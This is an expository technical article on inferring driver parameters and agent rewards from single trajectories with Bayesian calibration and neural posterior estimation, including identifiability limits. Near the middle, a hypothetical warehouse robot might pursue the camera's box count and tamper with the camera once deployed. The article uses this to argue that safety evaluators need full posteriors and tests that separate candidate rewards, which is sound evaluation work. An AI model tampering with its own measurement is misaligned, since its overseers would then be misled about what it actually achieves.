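# Inferring an agent's reward from one trajectory with neural posterior estimation, and the limits set by reward identifiability

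## Posteriors, simulators and rewards

Reward inference uses a record of what an agent did to work out what it was trying to achieve. The agent may be a person or a piece of software. In AI research, a reward is a rule that assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation, and the agent is modelled as trying to maximise the total over time. Developers usually know the reward they used in training, but the trained system may pursue a similar one instead, and its behaviour is one obvious source of evidence about which it pursues.

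Traffic engineers have a similar and better understood problem. Drivers differ in how closely they follow, how hard they brake and how fast they would like to go, and simulated traffic is only credible if it reproduces those differences. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (Kong, Zhang and Sun, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate such quantities from fifteen seconds of one car following another, recorded as 75 readings of the gap, the speed and the speed difference. For an AI agent, the counterpart would be one episode, a single run of a task from start to finish. What can an observer infer from one episode about what drives the agent, and with how much confidence?

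The second half of the question is harder because, as Kong and colleagues point out, several quite different sets of driver parameters can often explain the same trajectory. A good answer therefore has to give a range of candidate sets, with a weight on each.

### From prior to posterior

Bayesian inference produces exactly such a weighted range. Write θ for the unknown parameters and x for the data. The prior, p(θ), is the probability an observer gives to each value of θ before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of the data if θ were the true value. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of each value once the data are in:

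p(θ | x) = p(θ) × p(x | θ) / p(x)

Suppose a driver's only unknown is the time headway, the number of seconds by which the driver likes to trail the car ahead, and that it can take five values. An engineer thinks 1.6 seconds the likeliest. Then a recording arrives in which the driver follows rather closely. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Headway (seconds) | Prior | Likelihood of the recording | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
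|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.100 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.080 | 40% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.008 | 4% |
| 2.4 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1% |

The fourth column sums to 0.200, which is p(x), the overall probability of such a recording. Dividing each entry by this total gives the posterior. The most probable value has moved from 1.6 to 1.2 seconds, though not by much. A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown with a stated probability, given the observed data. Here, 1.2 to 1.6 seconds is a 90% credible interval.

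Unlike credible intervals, the confidence intervals of classical statistics guarantee how often a procedure would succeed over many repetitions of an experiment. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, recommend the Bayesian framework for events that happen once and about which there is real prior knowledge, such as a single episode. However, the posterior depends on the prior. If the engineer had started with 20% probability on every headway, the same recording would have left only 81% on the range from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds.

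### Simulators, and paying for inference in advance

The likelihoods in the table were given. In practice, scientists often don't have them and instead have a simulator, a program that takes parameters and produces a random outcome. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a thrown ball. The program takes a throwing angle, adds a random tailwind and some measurement error, and returns a distance. It is easy to run, but calculating the probability of a particular distance means accounting for every wind strength that could have contributed to it. That can be done for a single gust, but many scientific simulators contain thousands of hidden random events. The likelihood then requires a sum over all the paths the program could have taken, which *Pawsterior* (2026) calls "computationally infeasible".

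The thrown ball also shows why the whole posterior is useful. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one, but not one in between, so the posterior over the angle has two peaks. Averaging them would give an angle that the data almost rule out.

Engineers can evaluate the likelihood for some simulators, such as common driver models with simple random noise. They have long used Bayesian calibration to fit these models, computing a posterior over the parameters with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. This takes a lot of computation because every new driver needs a new run. Inferring rewards does too, because for each candidate reward an observer has to solve a planning problem to work out how an agent with that reward would behave.

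Amortised inference does most of its computation up front. A neural network trains once on many simulated cases whose true parameters are known, and then turns any new observation into a posterior in a single pass. Deistler and colleagues simulate 1,000 throws, train a network on them, and then read off posteriors for 13, 15 and 16 metres without another simulation. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) is the version in which the network learns the posterior itself. Training the network saves time overall only if there are enough observations to use it on. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* (Jang, Candan and Chowell, 2026) found that NPE took longer than MCMC on a simple epidemic model when training time was included. Amortisation makes more sense for thousands of drivers, or thousands of episodes from many agents.

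### What a reward is, formally

The standard model of an agent with a goal is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, build it from these parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which say how likely each next state is after an action;
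- a reward r(s, a), the payoff for taking an action in a state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's way of behaving: the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a given starting state if it follows that policy:

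V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Similarly, let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and then continuing as the agent normally does.

A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest Q. That assumption is awkward for inference, because a single slip would have probability zero under the agent's true reward and so would rule that reward out. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes better actions more often without always taking the best one:

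π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), with the sum running over all available actions b

The temperature τ sets how often the agent picks worse actions. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 98% of the time at τ = 0.25, 73% at τ = 1 and 56% at τ = 4. As τ approaches zero the agent becomes perfectly rational, and at very high temperatures it chooses at random.

Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula from different assumptions about the agent. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economic version the agent makes no mistakes. It responds to considerations that the observer cannot see, so its choices only look random. In the machine-learning version, the agent has a built-in preference for varying its actions. Both versions give the same probabilities, so choices of this kind cannot show which explanation is right. Any inference about rewards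 needs an assumed rule that turns a reward and an environment into behaviour. Such a rule is called a planner, and the Boltzmann rule is one example.

### Running the inference backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. The founding paper is *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000). They meant IRL to be used for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Two assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and the third handles the more realistic case of a limited number of recorded trajectories.

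In all three cases they ran into what they called degeneracy: the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. The simplest is the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace to a 1998 paper by Russell.

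To choose among the rewards that could explain an observed policy, Ng and Russell preferred the one that separates that policy most sharply from other policies. This tie-breaking rule makes the problem efficiently solvable, but nothing about an agent makes its actual reward more likely to be the one with the sharpest separation.

The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A navigation service doesn't need to identify a single reward as long as all the possible ones lead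 to good routes.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Practical non-identifiability is one of two reasons an observer may be unable to tell parameter values apart. It means that the available data cannot separate two values, though more data of the same kind could. For example, if a bathroom scale has a random error of about a kilogram, one weighing will not show whether someone has lost 300 grams, but the average of a few hundred weighings will.

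Structural non-identifiability means that no amount of data from the same setting can separate the values. For example, someone who buys one coffee and one bun every morning, and sees only the total on the receipt, will never learn the price of the coffee. They could work it out if they bought two coffees one morning.

Both occur in driving. Suppose one driver keeps 2 metres plus 1.6 seconds of travel behind the car ahead, and another keeps 7 metres plus 1.4 seconds. At a steady 25 metres per second both aim for a gap of 42 metres, so we could not distinguish them even after an hour at that speed. If the leader slows to 10 metres per second, the first driver's gap settles towards 18 metres and the second's towards 21. Similarly, *Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang, Delle Monache and Work, 2021) proved a general result for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a widely used five-parameter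 formula for a following car's acceleration. The parameters can in principle be recovered from almost any starting point, but not when the follower is already in equilibrium behind a leader at constant speed.

With measurement error, practical identifiability also matters. In a numerical test with a leader whose speed varied, Wang and colleagues searched for the two most different IDM drivers whose gaps matched almost perfectly, and found two that were fairly similar. The drivers could differ more as the allowed mean squared error between their gaps rose towards one square metre. They report that fits to real recordings have a mean squared error of one to two square metres at best.

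An observer can resolve practical non-identifiability with more recordings, but needs to see the agent in a new situation to resolve the structural kind. Ng and Russell's degeneracy is structural, so an evaluator who watches the same agent do the same task for longer may learn very little about its reward.

### Why one best guess is not enough

Kong and colleagues argue for posteriors over drivers because safety assessments depend on rare outcomes and on differences between drivers, which a single best fit hides. I think this argument applies even more strongly to rewards, because candidate rewards that fit all the behavior observed so far equally well can imply completely different next actions.

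A warehouse robot moves boxes onto a shelf while a camera counts them. One candidate reward increases with each box on the shelf, and another with each box the camera counts. As long as the camera works and the robot cannot reach it, the two rewards lead to the same actions, so the observed trajectory has the same likelihood under both and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If those odds are nine to one in favour of the shelf reward, a method that returns a single best guess returns the shelf reward, and the robot looks safe. But suppose the robot could tamper with the camera in deployment, and deploying it would bring a gain of 1 under the first reward and a loss of 50 under the second. The expected result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, so the robot should not be deployed. An episode in which the camera's count differs from the number of boxes on the shelf could help test which reward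 the robot has.

But the one-in-ten chance of the bad reward came entirely from the prior. An evaluator who had started at one in a thousand would have deployed the robot after watching the same episode and doing the same calculation. Dax and colleagues warn that Bayesian results hold only for the chosen prior. When the behaviour cannot distinguish two rewards, the prior alone determines their relative probability. A posterior over rewards is useful to a safety evaluator only if it comes with an account of which parts the data have informed.

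Because of that requirement, the task starts with driving, where an engineer can build a simulator, train a network on its output and test the result against ordinary Bayesian calibration on real highway recordings. The next step is to replace the driver's parameters with a reward and a planner. Before trusting the resulting posterior, the evaluator has to work out which rewards could never be told apart by observing the behaviour, and then check both the posterior and the assumed planner. If dangerous and harmless rewards still fit equally well, the evaluator has to gather more evidence from situations in which they would lead the agent to act differently.

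## Setting up the driver model and calibrating it by Bayes' rule

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM turns three readings into an acceleration: the gap s to the car ahead, the follower's speed v, and the speed difference Δv, which is positive when the follower is closing in. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published it in 2000. In its usual form it reads:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

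s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here s\* is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment. The other symbols are the five parameters, which describe the driver and the car together. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, centre their priors on these recommended values:

| Parameter | Meaning | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀, desired speed | the speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) |
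| s₀, jam distance | the gap the driver leaves in standing traffic | 2 m |
| T, time headway | the seconds of travel the driver adds to that gap when moving | 1.6 s |
| a, maximum acceleration | how hard the car pulls away on an empty road | 1.5 m/s² |
| b, comfortable braking | how hard the driver is content to brake | 1.67 m/s² |

When a car pulls away on an empty road, both subtracted terms are zero and it accelerates at a. As it speeds up, (v/v₀)⁴ grows, slowly at first and then quickly, until it cancels the 1 at the desired speed v₀. The last term compares the desired gap with the actual one and makes the driver brake when the car ahead is too close. The comfortable braking b only matters when the two cars' speeds differ. A driver with a high b wants less extra room when approaching a slower car, so they brake later and harder.

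For example, a driver with the recommended values might be travelling at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind the leader. If the leader is also travelling at 25 m/s, the desired gap is 42 metres and the driver accelerates gently, at 0.3 m/s². If the leader is travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap rises to 81 metres and the driver brakes at 1.7 m/s².

### What steady following cannot reveal

Calibration runs this formula backwards, from recorded motion to parameters, and some recordings contain nothing about some of the parameters. Suppose both cars hold the same constant speed. Then Δv is zero, which removes the only part of s\* that contains b. The acceleration is zero too, so the bracket must be zero whatever the value of a. Both parameters drop out, leaving a formula for the gap, which Wang and colleagues also give:

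s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

At 25 m/s, the driver with the recommended values keeps a gap of 42/0.826 = 50.8 metres. This is more than the desired 42 metres because at 42 the bracket would be slightly negative, and the car would drop back. Any other pair of s₀ and T with s₀ + 25T = 42 gives the same gap. Drivers A and B in the table below differ in this way. Driver C has a different desired speed as well.

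| Driver | v₀ (m/s) | s₀ (m) | T (s) | Gap at 25 m/s | Gap at 5 m/s | Gap at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 50.8 m | 10.0 m | 26.6 m |
| B | 33.3 | 6 | 1.44 | 50.8 m | 13.2 m | 28.2 m |
| C | 30 | 3.36 | 1.329 | 50.8 m | 10.0 m | 24.1 m |

At a steady 25 m/s the three drivers look identical. A second recording at 5 m/s distinguishes A from B but not A from C, because determining three unknowns requires gaps at three speeds.

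An engineer needs to see the driver speed up and slow down to estimate a and b, which could not be estimated from even a hundred steady speeds. In theory, a little variation is enough. Wang and colleagues found that all five parameters are identifiable from noise-free data if the follower starts in equilibrium and the leader's speed changes at a constant rate.

### The part of driving the formula misses

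Real drivers do not follow the formula exactly. They get distracted, they react to brake lights that the IDM ignores, and once they have started braking they tend to carry on. To give a recording a likelihood, the engineer adds a random acceleration, the residual, to the formula at each time step:

observed acceleration = IDM acceleration + ε

The simplest assumption is that each ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Zhang and Sun call the resulting model the Bayesian IDM. Independent errors are convenient and, according to *When Context Is Not Enough* (2025), still common in car-following models. But when Zhang and Sun plotted the difference between a real driver's acceleration and that of a well-fitted IDM, the plot was a smooth wave. A driver who was accelerating harder than the model predicted at one moment was usually still doing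 so a fifth of a second later.

Their alternative, the memory-augmented IDM, draws the whole series of errors from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. They chose a process in which the correlation between two errors t seconds apart is exp(−t²/2ℓ²). The length scale ℓ sets how long a deviation lasts. The correlation is 0.61 at t = ℓ and about 0.01 at t = 3ℓ.

This choice affects the inferred driver parameters by changing how much evidence a recording contains. Suppose σ is 0.2 m/s², and a driver accelerates 0.2 m/s² harder than the formula predicts for four seconds, which is 20 readings at five per second. If the errors are independent, parameters that removed the discrepancy would make each reading 1.65 times as probable and all 20 together about 22,000 times as probable, so the posterior moves a long way towards those parameters. If a single error lasts the whole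 four seconds, the 20 readings count as only one. The factor is then 1.65, so the posterior hardly moves and the discrepancy stays in the residual.

Kong and colleagues show this trade-off for a single pair of cars. With independent errors, their posterior favoured a large jam distance and weak braking. With correlated errors, the same recording gave a smaller jam distance, stronger braking and a longer headway. The driver's true parameters are unknown, so the recording cannot show which estimate is more accurate. Kong and colleagues therefore treat the inferred values as summaries that help predict the driver's motion rather than as verifiable traits.

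A flexible enough error process could explain almost any acceleration, so the residual can compete with the IDM to explain the data. Zhang and Sun prevent this with strong priors that favour small errors, so that the IDM has to explain as much as it can. The division between what the driver is like and what the driver happened to do therefore depends partly on the prior.

### Sampling one driver's posterior

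With a formula, a residual and a prior in place, MCMC can produce the posterior for one recording. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Start from any plausible set of parameters θ.
2. For each time step, compute the IDM acceleration from the recorded gap and speeds, and find the probability density of the error that would be needed to match the observed motion. With independent errors, the likelihood is the product of these densities.
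3. Pick a nearby set θ′ at random and compute its likelihood too.
4. Move to θ′ with probability p(θ′)p(x | θ′) / p(θ)p(x | θ), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay at θ.
5. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early steps, and keep the rest as samples.

The overall probability p(x) cancels out of the ratio in step 4, so the engineer never has to calculate it. Zhang and Sun use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a faster variant that chooses better moves by following the slope of the posterior. They run it for 5,000 steps before keeping any samples.

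Calibration is quick for a few dozen drivers if the errors are independent. Abodo, Berthaume and colleagues (2019), in *Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration*, calibrated an IDM on 54 drivers in under four minutes on one ordinary processor. Correlated errors take more computation because the likelihood then involves a matrix with a row and a column for every time step, and the work grows with the cube of the number of steps. Zhang and Sun cut their recordings into four-second segments of 20 readings and treated the segments as independent. This reduces the work about 150-fold for a 50-second recording, but the model cannot learn about correlations lasting longer than four seconds.

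Every new driver still needs a new run, which is the cost that amortised inference avoids.

### Pooled, per-driver and hierarchical calibration

An engineer with recordings of many drivers also has to decide how the drivers' parameters are related.

Pooled calibration assumes that all drivers share a single θ. Pooling provides plenty of data, but the posterior describes an average driver who may not resemble any real one, and the differences between drivers become part of the residual. More data narrow the posterior but don't make it more accurate for a particular driver.

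Per-driver calibration, which Zhang and Sun call unpooled, gives each driver d a separate θ_d and posterior. This allows for differences between drivers, but with under a minute of data on each, the estimate of θ_d can reflect chance features of the recording rather than driving style.

Hierarchical calibration is a compromise. It assumes that drivers come from a population and infers the population along with the individuals:

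ln θ_d ~ Normal(ln θ, Σ)

The logarithms keep every parameter positive. The matrix Σ describes how much drivers vary: if it is close to zero the result is nearly pooled, and if it is very large the result is nearly per-driver. In between, drivers with little data borrow from the rest. Suppose the population's headways average 1.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.4, and one driver's own recording points to 2.4 seconds, also give or take 0.4. The hierarchical estimate is halfway between, at 1.8. If a longer recording narrows the driver's own uncertainty to 0.1, the estimate moves to 2.33. (This treats headways as normally distributed, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

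Abodo and colleagues compared the hierarchical, pooled and per-driver versions on 207 episodes of car-following from a US study of driving through construction zones. With their tightest prior, the root-mean-square error was 0.153 for the hierarchical version, 0.184 for the pooled and 0.186 for the per-driver. With their loosest prior, all three errors were between 0.149 and 0.155. These figures measure fit to the calibration data. The loosely constrained posteriors fitted better, but Abodo and colleagues warned that the data set was too small to trust them on new driving.

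### Results on German highways

Zhang and Sun ran all three versions, with both kinds of residual, on HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways. They kept only pairs of cars that stayed together for more than 50 seconds, reduced the recordings to five readings a second, and picked ten car drivers and ten truck drivers at random. To test the fits, they simulated three-second stretches of driving for one of the cars and one of the trucks, using the average of each posterior. These are the results for the car, number 273:

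| Calibration | Errors | v₀ | s₀ | T | a | b | Gap error after calibration (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (all cars) | independent | 14.5 | 2.95 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Pooled (all cars) | correlated | 12.2 | 2.83 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 2.14 | 0.24 |
| Hierarchical | independent | 29.6 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 0.34 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| Hierarchical | correlated | 18.9 | 3.42 | 2.59 | 0.38 | 1.65 | 0.22 |
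| Per-driver | independent | 15.6 | 2.81 | 2.51 | 0.48 | 1.69 | 0.35 |
| Per-driver | correlated | 15.7 | 2.61 | 2.58 | 0.48 | 1.73 | 0.22 |

Correlated errors improved the simulated gap in every version, and for the truck as well. Treating drivers individually helped a lot when errors were independent but only a little when they were correlated. The errors vary a lot between stretches, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.25 metres for this car. Both test drivers were among the 20 used for calibration, so the table shows how well each version describes drivers it was calibrated on.

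In the parameter columns, this driver's headway is between 2.5 and 2.8 seconds in all four individual calibrations, far from the pooled value of about one second. That looks like a real feature of the driver. The desired speed, however, ranges from 15.6 to 29.6 m/s (56 to 107 km/h). It differs most between the two individual fits with independent errors, yet their gap errors are the same to the nearest centimetre.

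The recordings constrain the desired speed v₀ only weakly because of how Zhang and Sun selected them. They used pairs that stayed in view for over 50 seconds, and the drone filmed only 420 metres of road, so these drivers were in stop-and-go traffic, averaging less than 8.4 m/s. At 8.4 m/s, the desired-speed term (v/v₀)⁴ is 0.004 if v₀ is 33.3 m/s and 0.03 if v₀ is 20 m/s. With a maximum acceleration of about 0.5 m/s², switching between these two values changes the predicted acceleration by roughly 0.01 m/s², while the typical error is around 0.2 m/s². Zhang and Sun found that a strong prior fixed v₀ near whatever value they had set, and that a vague one left it unidentified. Because the parameters are correlated, changing the prior on one could also noticeably shift the posteriors of others.

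### Longer memories

The fitted length scale was about 1.5 seconds, so in the memory-augmented IDM a deviation has faded after about five. Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, replaced the Gaussian process with an autoregressive one, in which each error is a weighted sum of the last p errors plus a fresh independent shock:

ε(t) = ρ₁ε(t−1) + … + ρₚε(t−p) + η(t)

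With p = 0, this model reduces to the Bayesian IDM. The full model allows negative correlations, which the HighD drivers had, whereas the earlier Gaussian process allows only positive ones. A driver who accelerates harder than the formula predicts tends to keep doing so for up to five seconds, and then to accelerate less than predicted between five and ten seconds later. The driver may be correcting for having come too close or fallen too far behind.

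In five-second simulations of 20 vehicles, the average gap error was 0.60 metres with independent errors, 0.52 with the Gaussian process and 0.43 with five autoregressive terms. Adding more terms brought almost no improvement. The estimates of driver behaviour also depended considerably on the assumption about noise. With independent errors, the German drivers' comfortable braking was 1.5 m/s² and their desired speed was 21 m/s, compared with 4.1 m/s² and 30 m/s with one autoregressive term, and 3.4 m/s² and 27 m/s with five. The five-term estimates are more credible because that model predicts better and its errors look more like the real ones, but Zhang and colleagues also needed very strong priors to keep the autoregressive part from explaining behaviour that the IDM should explain.

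Later work relaxes the remaining assumption that errors behave the same way in all situations. *Stochastic Modeling and Simulations of Car-Following Behaviors* (Zhang, 2025) describes a version of the model in which errors last longer in smooth driving than in abrupt transitions, and are smaller in dangerous moments. When the leader brakes hard, every driver has to brake, so drivers differ less.

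### Good fits and wrong parameters

Errors can go unnoticed in more ways when a simulation covers a whole road. In the August 2026 working paper *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, including Zhang and Sun, argue that the supposedly automatic calibration of traffic simulators depends on a lot of unreported manual work. Researchers choose the allowed ranges, leave out parameters they consider unimportant and adjust the starting conditions by hand. Readers then cannot tell how much of a good fit is due to the method.

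Hickert and colleagues also describe how wrong parameters can produce a good fit. If the simulation has too few cars entering the road, an unrealistically aggressive driving style can partly make up for it, and vice versa. They argue this without measuring how often it happens. Their closest evidence comes from comparing several calibration methods on a small simulated road with 400 vehicles. Two of the methods matched the vehicle counts at the detectors about equally well, with errors of 3.6 and 3.7, a difference well within the variation between runs. But their errors in traffic speed were 18% and 5%. An engineer who looked only at the counts would have had no reason to prefer either method. Because the target traffic was itself simulated, they should have been able to compare the calibrated parameters with the true ones, but they report only how well the traffic matched.

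Changing a single setting that is not usually thought of as part of the driver, such as the simulator's time step, by 10% could more than double the error in simulated speeds. A posterior over driver parameters is conditional on everything the engineer held fixed, including the time step, the exponent of 4 in the IDM and the form of the residual, so reusing it with other settings means simulating different drivers.

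The memory-augmented IDM matched the vehicle counts slightly worse than the simulator's default settings did, with an error of 5.9 against 5.1. The comparison is not quite fair, because this method calibrates only car-following, while the more successful methods tested also adjusted other parts of the simulation. Still, the result shows that a driver model can reproduce three seconds of one car following another without producing realistic traffic on a road.

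A more demanding test is to predict driving in conditions the calibration data did not cover. If an engineer had calibrated driver A at a steady 25 m/s and settled on B's parameters, every further recording at that speed would have matched the predictions, but one recording at 5 m/s would have shown a gap three metres shorter than predicted.

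## Training a network to return the posterior

MCMC starts from one recording and searches for parameters that could explain it. NPE starts from the parameters instead:

1. Draw a set of parameters θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ to get a trajectory x, and store the pair. Repeat these two steps thousands of times.
3. Pass each trajectory through an encoder, a network that compresses it into a short list of numbers.
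4. Feed that list into a second network, which returns a probability density over parameters, q(θ | x). Adjust both networks so that q gives a higher density to the parameters that actually produced x.

The engineer never has to calculate a likelihood, only to run the simulator.

In a simple example, the posterior can be calculated exactly and compared with a network's output. Let the prior on θ be N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the simulator produce x by adding normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to θ. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior N(x/2, 0.5), which is N(1, 0.5) when x is 2. In the simulated pairs, the values of θ that produced an x close to 2 also approximately follow N(1, 0.5). A network that returns a mean and a variance for each x can therefore learn the posterior by fitting these pairs, without using Bayes' theorem.

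### Normalising flows

Real posteriors are often skewed, curved or split into several peaks, so a mean and a variance can't describe them fully. The usual choice for q is a normalising flow, a network that turns draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one through a series of invertible steps. In the example, one step is enough, θ = x/2 + 0.71u, where u is drawn from N(0, 1).

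Training also requires the density at a given θ. Because every step is invertible, the program can run the flow backwards to find the u that leads to θ, and then apply the change-of-variables formula:

q(θ | x) = p₀(u) × |det(∂u/∂θ)|

Here p₀ is the standard normal density. The determinant corrects for stretching and squeezing. The example's flow squeezes the bell curve to 71% of its width, so the density must rise by a factor of 1/0.71 = 1.41 to keep the total probability at 1. At x = 2 and θ = 1, u is zero and the density is 0.399 × 1.41 = 0.564, which is the peak of N(1, 0.5).

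With several parameters, a common design is the masked autoregressive flow, which handles them in order and lets each depend on the ones before. Take the driver who follows at a steady 25 m/s with a known desired speed, where any jam distance s₀ and headway T with s₀ + 25T = 42 fit equally well. One layer of the flow would look like this:

T = m₁(x) + k₁(x)u₁

s₀ = m₂(x, T) + k₂(x, T)u₂

The network can represent the trade-off by learning m₂ = 42 − 25T with a small k₂. Draws then lie along a narrow ridge of equally good pairs. The determinant is 1/(k₁k₂), so the density takes little compute. Stacking several layers produces more complicated shapes.

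Flow matching, a newer alternative, replaces the fixed series of steps with a learned velocity at every point, which gradually turns random noise into samples from the posterior. *Tokenised Flow Matching for Hierarchical Simulation Based Inference* (2026) points out that this puts very few constraints on the network's design. However, sampling is slower, according to *GenSBI* (2026), because each draw has to follow the velocity through many small steps.

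### Why the objective leads to the posterior

The training objective is the average of log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs. With enough pairs, this approaches an expectation over the joint distribution p(θ, x), which splits into an average over data and, for each x, an average over the posterior:

E[log q(θ | x)] = E over p(x) of { E over p(θ | x) of [log q(θ | x)] }

Adding and subtracting log p(θ | x) inside the braces gives

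E[log q(θ | x)] = E[log p(θ | x)] − E over p(x) of KL( p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Because the term E[log p(θ | x)] does not depend on the network, maximising the expected log density minimises the average divergence from the true posterior, even though the true posterior is unknown and the program never calculates it.

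In the example, the exact posterior has an average loss (minus the log density) of 1.07. A network that returns the right mean but half the right variance has a loss of 1.23, and one that returns the right mean but double the variance has a loss of 1.17. Overconfidence raises the loss more than underconfidence because the true θ sometimes lands where q has almost no density.

For the same reason, this objective pushes q to cover every peak of the posterior. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the network's own draws, so q can miss a peak completely. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, compared the two objectives on problems such as finding the centres of two clusters of points. They scored each method by how well parameters drawn from its posterior predicted the data, with lower scores better. The NPE objective scored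 2.50 when q was a single normal distribution and 0.62 when q was a flow. The reverse objective with a flow scored 0.47, about the same as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at 0.48.

A likely reason is that swapping the labels of the two clusters changes nothing in the data, so the posterior has two equally good peaks. A normal distribution that has to cover both puts much of its probability between them, where the predictions are bad. A method that finds only one peak predicts just as well as one that finds both, so prediction scores do not penalise it. Missing a peak would be a serious failure for an evaluator who wants to know whether a dangerous reward fits as well as a harmless one. The reverse objective also requires a likelihood, which many simulators lack.

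### What the guarantee requires

The derivation assumes unlimited simulations. With too few, a flexible network can memorise its training pairs, and the posteriors it returns for new data are then too narrow. Deistler and colleagues recommend holding back some simulated pairs and stopping training when performance on them no longer improves.

The density also has to be flexible enough to match the true posterior. A single normal distribution cannot represent the two peaks in the posterior over the thrown ball's angle, however many throws the network is trained on.

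The encoder must keep whatever the trajectory reveals about the parameters. If it returned only a driver's average gap and speed, the network would learn the correct posterior given those averages. But that posterior would be wide for maximum acceleration and comfortable braking even if the recording contained clear evidence about both. Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019), in *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference*, tested this on noisy counts of predators and prey. When they replaced nine standard summary statistics with a recurrent network that read the raw series, the posteriors became much narrower and moved closer to the true parameters.

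Lastly, the real data have to resemble the simulations. The average divergence covers only data that the simulator produces, so training doesn't constrain the network's output for other data. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network can return a spurious posterior for a strange recording, rather than a very wide one.

How closely the simulations must resemble real data depends on the parameter being inferred. Oberhofer, Weber and colleagues trained a network on simulated electricity-grid frequencies with independent noise and tested it on correlated noise (*Neural Posterior Estimation for Empirical Power System Time Series*, 2026). They measured correlation by the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for independent noise and higher for noise that persists. Most of the posteriors stayed reasonably well calibrated up to an exponent of about 0.6, but the posterior for the noise's size did not.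 A network trained on simulated drivers with independent errors would face a similar mismatch, because real drivers' deviations last for seconds.

### Training in rounds

A wide prior wastes simulations, because most of them look nothing like the recording of interest. Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, suggested working in rounds. They first train a rough network on draws from the prior, apply it to the recording, and use the resulting estimate as the proposal, the distribution that supplies parameters for the next round. On a toy problem with a known answer, they got a good posterior from 1,800 simulations in total, compared with the 10,000 they used when drawing from the prior.

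However, changing where the parameters come from also changes what the network learns. The training pairs now follow p̃(θ)p(x | θ), where p̃ is the proposal, so the same derivation leads to the posterior that would be correct if p̃ were the prior:

p̃(θ | x) ∝ p(θ | x) × p̃(θ)/p(θ)

Suppose the proposal in the small example is N(1, 0.25). Normal distributions combine by adding their precisions, where precision is one divided by variance. The proposal has precision 4 and the observation has precision 1, so the result has precision 5 and variance 0.2. Its mean is the precision-weighted average (4 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 1.2. The network therefore returns N(1.2, 0.2) instead of the correct N(1, 0.5), and its 95% credible interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 instead of from −0.4 to 2.4.

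The error arises because the proposal already reflects the observation, so the observation is counted again. If each round used the previous round's uncorrected output as its proposal, the second round would give N(1.33, 0.33), the posterior after two independent observations of 2. The tenth would give N(1.82, 0.09), with the network growing more certain each round without any new data.

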